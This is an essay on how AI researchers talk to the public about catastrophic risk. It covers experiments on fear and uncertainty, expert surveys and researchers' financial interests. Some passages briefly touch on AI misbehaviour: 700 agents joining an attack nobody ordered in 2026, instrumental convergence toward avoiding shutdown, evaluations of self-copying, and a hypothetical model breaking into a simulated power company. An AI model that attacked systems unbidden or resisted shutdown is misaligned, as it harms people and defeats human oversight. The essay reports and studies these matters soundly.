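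*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about distraction. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, two with Americans only and one with Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all the texts would sound alike.

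The headlines about existential risk worked as warnings. On a five-point scale, they raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently change how people saw immediate harms:

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
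| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, some results would look significant by chance. The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that suggests a distraction, and it disappeared when they repeated the test. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

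This is good evidence that learning about extinction risk does not stop readers caring about bias. It doesn't fully answer the critics, who are often concerned about legislators and funders. A minister with time for one AI bill may have to choose between two dangers, even if voters worry about both. *Attention on existential risk from AI* examines more relevant evidence, including policy and funding, and argues that current harms have probably not received less attention as a result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and says that people should normally assume such claims of distraction are false. That seems too strong, because the experiments measured what people said minutes after reading some headlines.

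### Crying wolf

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. The company said people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI wrote then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

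Newspapers had reported that OpenAI had built a model, GPT-2, that was too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and of preventing others from checking its work. Two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the model in August, three months before OpenAI did, and nothing terrible happened. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and sceptics still bring it up when a company calls a new model dangerous.

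OpenAI had a reasonable defence. In February it had said that it was not sure the decision was right and that it was testing a release method that might be needed later. It published what it learned at each stage. The predicted harms eventually arrived, when cheaper and better models began to fill the internet with machine-written spam. But people judge a warning by the version they heard, and most had heard that the model was dangerous without hearing that OpenAI was testing how to release it.

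Years without a catastrophe are some evidence against a warning, though they don't prove it false. Suppose one group of scientists puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent a year, another puts it at 1 per cent, and an observer thinks each group equally likely to be right. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is 59 per cent if the first group is right (0.9⁵) and 95 per cent if the second is. After five such years, the observer should lower her confidence in the first group from 50 to 38 per cent. That is still too high for her to dismiss the group's warning, but the group would be wrong to say that the five years mean nothing.

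People who warn of extinction cannot build a track record on that prediction alone, because nobody would survive to confirm it. They also need to make predictions about earlier events. Coxon did so when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but the word "could" will make his prediction hard to prove wrong. A prediction that agents would break out of a company's test environment by a certain date would have been far easier to check.

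### AI as a normal technology

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommend a very different way of talking to the public. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, they argue that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects depend on how people use it. A technology can be normal in this sense and still change the world, as electricity and the internet did.

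Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating what a model can do from what organisations do with it. A hospital may take years to adopt a program that already works, because it has to test the program, train staff and satisfy regulators. They therefore expect AI to change the economy over decades, which leaves time to find and fix problems. They also think that a model's safety depends heavily on where and how it is used. A model that writes a convincing email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so much of the defence has to come from things like spam filters. They call the danger of a model turning on humanity speculative, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than adopt drastic measures against that danger alone.

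This approach has several advantages for earning trust. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people to believe less, and much of what they say can be checked against the history of earlier technologies. They give officials and citizens familiar things to do. They also discuss the harms that participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments considered most likely. They don't flatter the companies, because they don't describe AI as godlike or monstrous.

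Listeners may hear only the reassurance. The AAAI panel also called for attention to nearer problems and said the radical outcomes were unlikely, but five years later many of its members' colleagues had changed their minds. British ministers had scientific support for thinking that the risk from BSE was remote. Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful than the ministers because they publish their reasoning and discuss what might go wrong. But a politician who wants to do nothing can quote the title of their essay without the rest.

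The accidents of 2026 partly fit the view that AI is a normal technology. OpenAI had failed to apply its own monitoring and had overlooked a warning in May, failures that any safety engineer would recognise. But some 700 agents also joined an attack that no human had ordered, and a precedent for that is harder to find. Electricity has killed many people, but not through machines communicating with each other about how to cause harm. Researchers can still describe AI as a normal technology in good faith, as long as they say what evidence would change their minds.

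### Does a warning need something to do?

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly about subjects such as smoking, HIV and dangerous driving. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Messages that depicted more danger changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would score higher than one who did not about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

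Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they also told people that they were able to do what the message recommended, or that doing it would help, and 0.21 when they didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that frightening people without offering them a way out backfired on average, though some theorists had predicted it would. So a warning can work without an action, but it seems to work about twice as well with one. The comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways too.

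In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Messages worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a habit. Not everyone accepts that fear appeals are so safe. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that a 2013 analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found negative effects.

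A smoker who sees a frightening advertisement can stop smoking, but a nurse who reads that AI might cause extinction can't do much about it by herself. The one-sentence statement of 2023 included no action for her to take. She could sign the 2025 statement, which is easy and only has to be done once, but she might doubt that it would help. According to The Straits Times, most Americans already want federal officials to play a major role in setting AI safety standards, and 73 per cent of people in the same poll thought safe development more important than staying ahead of other countries. Such people may not need more frightening, and a researcher might help them more by explaining which bill to support and why it would reduce the danger.

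Almost none of this research was about distant risks that only governments and companies can control. Tannenbaum and colleagues also did not examine trust, and a message can persuade people to get a check-up but leave them resenting those who scared them.

### Trust in the person who warns

The recent experiments on AI warnings also did not measure trust in the people giving the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 other outcomes, including support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, and their participants read headlines rather than the words of a particular scientist. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages make people engage with AI policy. They argue that stories of extinction have not produced lasting activism, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of them work for organisations that campaign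 on AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that mobilise people. A message can do that without increasing trust in AI scientists.

Campaigners' polls don't fill the gap either. In a survey of 1,004 likely voters, published with the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. But respondents chose between opposing statements that the campaigners had presumably written or approved, and people can support human oversight without trusting AI researchers.

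The closest evidence on how public warnings affect a scientist's credibility comes from climate science. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a post by an invented climate scientist. Depending on the version, he only reported a finding, warned about the effects of climate change, or urged people to act. His credibility stayed about the same even when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

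If AI scientists can expect similar treatment, a warning by itself or a request for a policy their audience finds reasonable should do little harm to their credibility. A call for an unpopular policy might do more. By 2026 most Americans wanted AI development to slow down but very few wanted it to stop altogether, so Coxon's call for a temporary ban on more capable models is probably a greater risk to his credibility than anything he said about extinction.

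## Admitting uncertainty, disagreement and financial interests

Researchers who warn the public about AI don't know how likely a catastrophe is, and they disagree about it. Many also own shares in a company that sells AI. The same goes for researchers who reassure the public. Anyone deciding whom to trust would want to know this, but scientists often fear that admitting it will make them look incompetent or corrupt.

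### Ranges and vague caveats

For uncertainty, that fear seems exaggerated. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, reported four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Their average ratings on seven-point scales were as follows:

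| What people rated | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure and vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the number | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain but did not significantly reduce their trust in it or in the writers. The vague caveat reduced trust in both. In the later online experiments, the caveat still reduced trust in the number but did not significantly reduce trust in the people behind it. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, apparently because readers did not recognize it as a sign of uncertainty.

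The BBC experiment ran in October 2019 in a real news story about unemployment. Some of its 1,531 readers saw that the rate was 3.9 per cent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They thought the figure less certain than the other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from 10,519 people who were shown statistics about COVID-19. A range may have slightly lowered their trust in the number, but it did not affect their trust in the source.

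Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range sounds precise, so people are less inclined to take it as a sign of incompetence. A simpler explanation is that a vague caveat gives readers less information. Someone who hears that a figure could be higher or lower can't tell whether it might be wrong by 1 per cent or by half, and has good reason to trust it less. But in the second experiment, readers reacted similarly to ranges half or twice the original width, so a scientist can't assume that the public will notice when her range is alarmingly wide.

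These averages may also hide opposite reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, earlier studies of environmental risks found that 25 to 49 per cent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite.

### What does a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe mean?

In September 2026, several AI researchers publicly estimated how likely human extinction was. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of these estimates. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* reports the fourth, which Geoffrey Hinton gave to the BBC.

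| Researcher | Chance of extinction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Next decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | A decade | None stated |

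These numbers come from a different process than the statistics in the experiments, although they look similar. British statisticians calculate the unemployment rate from a survey of households, and they can work out how much the answer would vary if they had surveyed other households. Another statistician with the same data should get the same range. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so Hubinger's 10 per cent expresses how strongly he believes something. A colleague who has read the same papers can say 1 per cent without either of them having miscalculated.

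A researcher who said "between 2 and 30 per cent" would only be giving a vaguer opinion, though the range would look more scientific. Van der Bles and colleagues tested statements of uncertainty about past and present facts, and they note that uncertainty about the future is a separate matter. Their results therefore don't show that a researcher can announce a 10 per cent chance of extinction without losing trust.

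Estimates of this kind are also hard to compare. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10 per cent in ten years would mean about 1 per cent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)), and Williams's 70 per cent in three years would mean about 33 per cent a year (1 − 0.3^(1/3)). Williams's figure is seven times Hubinger's, but the yearly risk is about 30 times as high. Neither necessarily thinks the risk is constant, and Williams was assuming that nobody regulates AI or slows it down. Newspapers easily lose such details. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", but Hubinger had written about the next ten years.

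Some researchers describe risk in words instead of numbers. Paul Christiano, known for his work on AI alignment, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Such wording avoids false precision, but one reader will take "meaningful" to mean 1 per cent and another to mean 40 per cent.

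Hinton's approach was probably the best of these. He gave a number and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". A caveat like that may well lower trust in the number, and it should, because the number deserves less trust than the unemployment rate. He could have helped listeners more by explaining why he chose 10 per cent rather than 1, and what would change his estimate.

### How much do AI researchers disagree?

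A listener who hears four researchers cannot know how typical they are. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish in the field's leading conferences and journals. It published its fourth survey in September 2026. The project emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report whose title means "It is not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid".

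The researchers were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 per cent because some answers were very high. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more. A journalist could truthfully report either that about half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster or that almost half think the chance is lower.

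They were just as divided about what to do. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 another survey had found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers may have changed their minds after that summer's accidents, but the two surveys also differed in their questions and respondents.

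Only about a tenth of those invited answered the AI Impacts survey, so worried researchers could be over-represented. Katja Grace, who leads it, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this probably makes little difference. The invitation did not mention risk, and in 2023 respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but another problem is that many of the people behind the headline figure are experts in building AI who have hardly considered the question. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading companies, whom the public hears from most, are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less.

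The wording of the questions also matters a great deal. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same odds of all occupations being fully automatable only by 2098. Grace also mentions a study in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". She notes that researchers have seen this effect only once, but somebody whose answer can change that much doesn't have a precise probability in mind.

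Differences in definition can create disagreement or hide it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The examples given were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A financial crash could meet that standard without killing anybody, so this 10 per cent is barely comparable with Hubinger's.

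### Why they disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they have read different things. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The other experts cannot have rejected an argument they had never heard, but those who knew it may have learned it in a community that already believed it.

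But sharing arguments does not always reduce disagreement. In a 2024 project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics work together to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the most useful questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about the longer term, so the public may see it continue for many years.

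Individual researchers are also unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Two confident researchers on a television panel can make the field look split into two confident camps, when many of their colleagues would say they don't know.

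### What people infer from a consensus

When climate scientists tell the public that 97 per cent of them agree that people are causing global warming, the message works partly by changing what people think of the scientists. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked 847 Americans to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 per cent of climate scientists agreed. At each level, participants rated how likely human-caused climate change was, how able the scientists were to find the truth, and how likely they were to ignore the evidence.

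Each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief in climate change by an average of 0.24 points out of 100. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Going from 50 to 97 per cent agreement would raise belief by about 11 points, perceived skill by 7 and perceived bias by 5. It makes sense to infer both skill and bias from agreement, because scientists may agree when they have all found the truth or when they all share a prejudice. For 54 per cent of participants, belief fell when agreement rose from 97 to 99 per cent. Some of them may have answered carelessly, and others may have found near-unanimity suspicious.

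The researchers also gave other participants a paragraph about either the history of climate science or the institutions that limit bias in it. The paragraph about history raised belief in climate change by about 2.4 points, but neither paragraph reduced perceived bias much. This is discouraging for AI scientists, whom Americans rate well below other scientists on trustworthiness but fairly close to them on competence. If nearly all AI scientists announced that AI was safe, many people might conclude that they were protecting their industry, and a paragraph about the institutions that limit bias in their field would probably not help.

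AI scientists have no such consensus about catastrophe. Climate scientists agree on the cause of warming that they have measured for decades, while AI scientists disagree about the risk of extinction from systems that nobody has built. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question and got answers close to the researchers' median. This agreement adds little evidence, since the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included reports of the surveys.

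Most researchers agree on some more modest claims. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety and 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread. A scientist can tell the public about these majorities without pretending that her colleagues also agree about extinction, which some readers of the joint extinction statements may have assumed.

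The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has to describe the whole field fairly. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. It says experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate sharply. It does not put questions to a vote or produce an average probability of disaster. The report is more open about disagreement than the 1975 Asilomar statement, whose organisers refused to publish one group's dissent at length.

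A reader who learns that "some experts" hold a view can't tell whether that means 5 per cent of them or 50. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deals with a similar problem by defining its terms numerically, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. AI experts could seldom justify a probability for the danger itself, but they could say how many of their colleagues hold each view.

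Disagreement among scientists can reduce public trust in them even when they describe it well. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) asked Americans why experts disagree about forecasts. People with little education or knowledge of the topic tended to blame incompetence. Those who thought they knew more about it tended to blame financial or ideological bias, while the most educated tended to say that the world is complex. An AI researcher who tells the public that her field is divided should therefore explain why, or many listeners will assume that the experts are incompetent or biased.

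### Pay and shares

People can reasonably suspect AI researchers of financial bias. If a researcher owns shares in an AI company, her warnings are less credible as well as her reassurances, because warnings can also raise the share price by making the company's models seem powerful or by leading to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

In an invented example, researchers with no financial stake call a dangerous model dangerous 80 per cent of the time and a safe model safe 90 per cent of the time. Among company researchers, 60 per cent are just as honest and accurate, 20 per cent always say the model is safe and 20 per cent always say it is dangerous. A listener initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

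| What the researcher says | Chance that it is true, no stake | Chance that it is true, company researcher |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is safe" | 82% | 70% |
| "The model is dangerous" | 89% | 72% |

The company researchers' testimony is still some evidence, and they may know things that outsiders don't. But the honest ones lose credibility because listeners can't tell them apart from the rest.

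Fear of losing shares can also keep employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the company, refused to sign the agreement, although he said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report. Other former employees may have withheld warnings, so a lack of public complaints from staff under such agreements is weak evidence that they have none.

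Some AI researchers admit that they have a financial interest. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about the series, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because an AI laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, said he would leave if he did not believe that his work reduced the danger. He may be right, but people in well-paid jobs have a financial reason to believe that their work does good.

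People who warn from outside the companies have interests too, since many work for organisations whose donors worry about extinction. Palisade broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon. It admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to accept an interview.

### Does disclosing an interest help?

Experiments in medicine suggest people discount research when they learn a company paid for it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. The doctors marked down well-designed trials about as much as poor ones, so disclosure made them more cautious without helping them tell good research from bad. John Besley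 and colleagues (2017) found that members of the public thought worse of a research partnership if it included a company, even when it also included a university and a public body.

Disclosing a financial interest can also do harm. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for some of the exaggeration but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of people who had heard no disclosure.

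An AI researcher who mentions her shares therefore lets listeners know that they should be careful, but not how careful to be. She could help by saying roughly how much of her wealth the shares make up and whether her employer approved her statement. Some researchers could also afford to sell their shares or give them away, which would remove one motive but leave their salary and their loyalty to colleagues.

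### Taking a side on policy

A scientist who argues for a particular law may seem to have an interest in it even if she has no money at stake. In the 2017 experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, a climate scientist's credibility suffered only when he recommended more nuclear power. In *Controversy matters*, a follow-up published later that year, several of the same researchers looked at how disputed both the topic and the remedy were. In a 2021 survey by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, most Germans and Americans supported policy advocacy by climate researchers.

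Party politics seems more dangerous. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In 2021, Floyd Zhang (2023) showed the endorsement to some of 4,260 Americans. Trump supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* much less and American scientists in general somewhat less, while Biden supporters' views hardly changed. Endorsing a candidate is different from asking for a law, but the public may treat them the same way if AI scientists call for a slowdown that a president opposes.

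None of these experiments involved a scientist asking for a policy that might benefit her employer. Climate researchers mostly work for universities and public bodies, so the finding that advocacy did little harm may not apply to an employee of an AI company who supports licences for AI developers.

### Two statements about one model

Imagine that the head of safety at an AI company has to tell reporters about a new model. She could say:

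> Our new model is safe. We tested it thoroughly, and experts agree that it poses no serious risk.

Or she could say:

> We tried 400 times to make the model break into a simulated power company, and it succeeded 6 times, or 1.5 per cent (range 0.6 to 3.2 per cent). We don't know how it would behave in situations we haven't tested. Two of our five outside reviewers wanted us to delay the release. I own shares in the company.

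The confident statement would probably persuade more people when they first hear it. It contains no caveat to lower their trust, and its claim of a consensus makes the experts seem skilled. Some listeners would discount it because she works for the company, though nothing in it would prompt them to.

The range in the candid statement should do little harm, because it describes a measurement, like the ranges that van der Bles and colleagues tested. Her admission about untested situations is closer to the vague caveat they tested, and would probably make people trust the result less, as they should. Disclosing that the reviewers were divided might make her team look less skilled, though perhaps also less like a group that agrees about everything. Disclosing the shares would lead people to discount the whole statement. The COVID-19 vaccine experiments by Petersen and colleagues suggest that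 this frankness might still make people trust her more, but make them less willing to accept the model.

These predictions are more reliable about the direction of the effects than their size. Readers of the BBC story already trusted the statisticians, rating them above 5 out of 7, while AI scientists start from a lower level. But almost half of Americans had no view in 2024 on whether AI scientists are trustworthy, so a single statement might shift opinion of them more easily than opinion of climate scientists. The doctors in Kesselheim's study knew how to read a trial, whereas most people who hear about an AI test don't know what a good one looks like. No experiment has combined all these admissions in one statement, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

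The comparison also changes if the model later breaks into a real power company. The confident statement would then be false, and people would remember it much as the British remembered being told that beef was safe. The candid one would still be true, and the vaccine study by Stedtnitz and colleagues suggests it would give her some protection. But people would also remember that two reviewers had asked for a delay, and would want to know why she had not listened.
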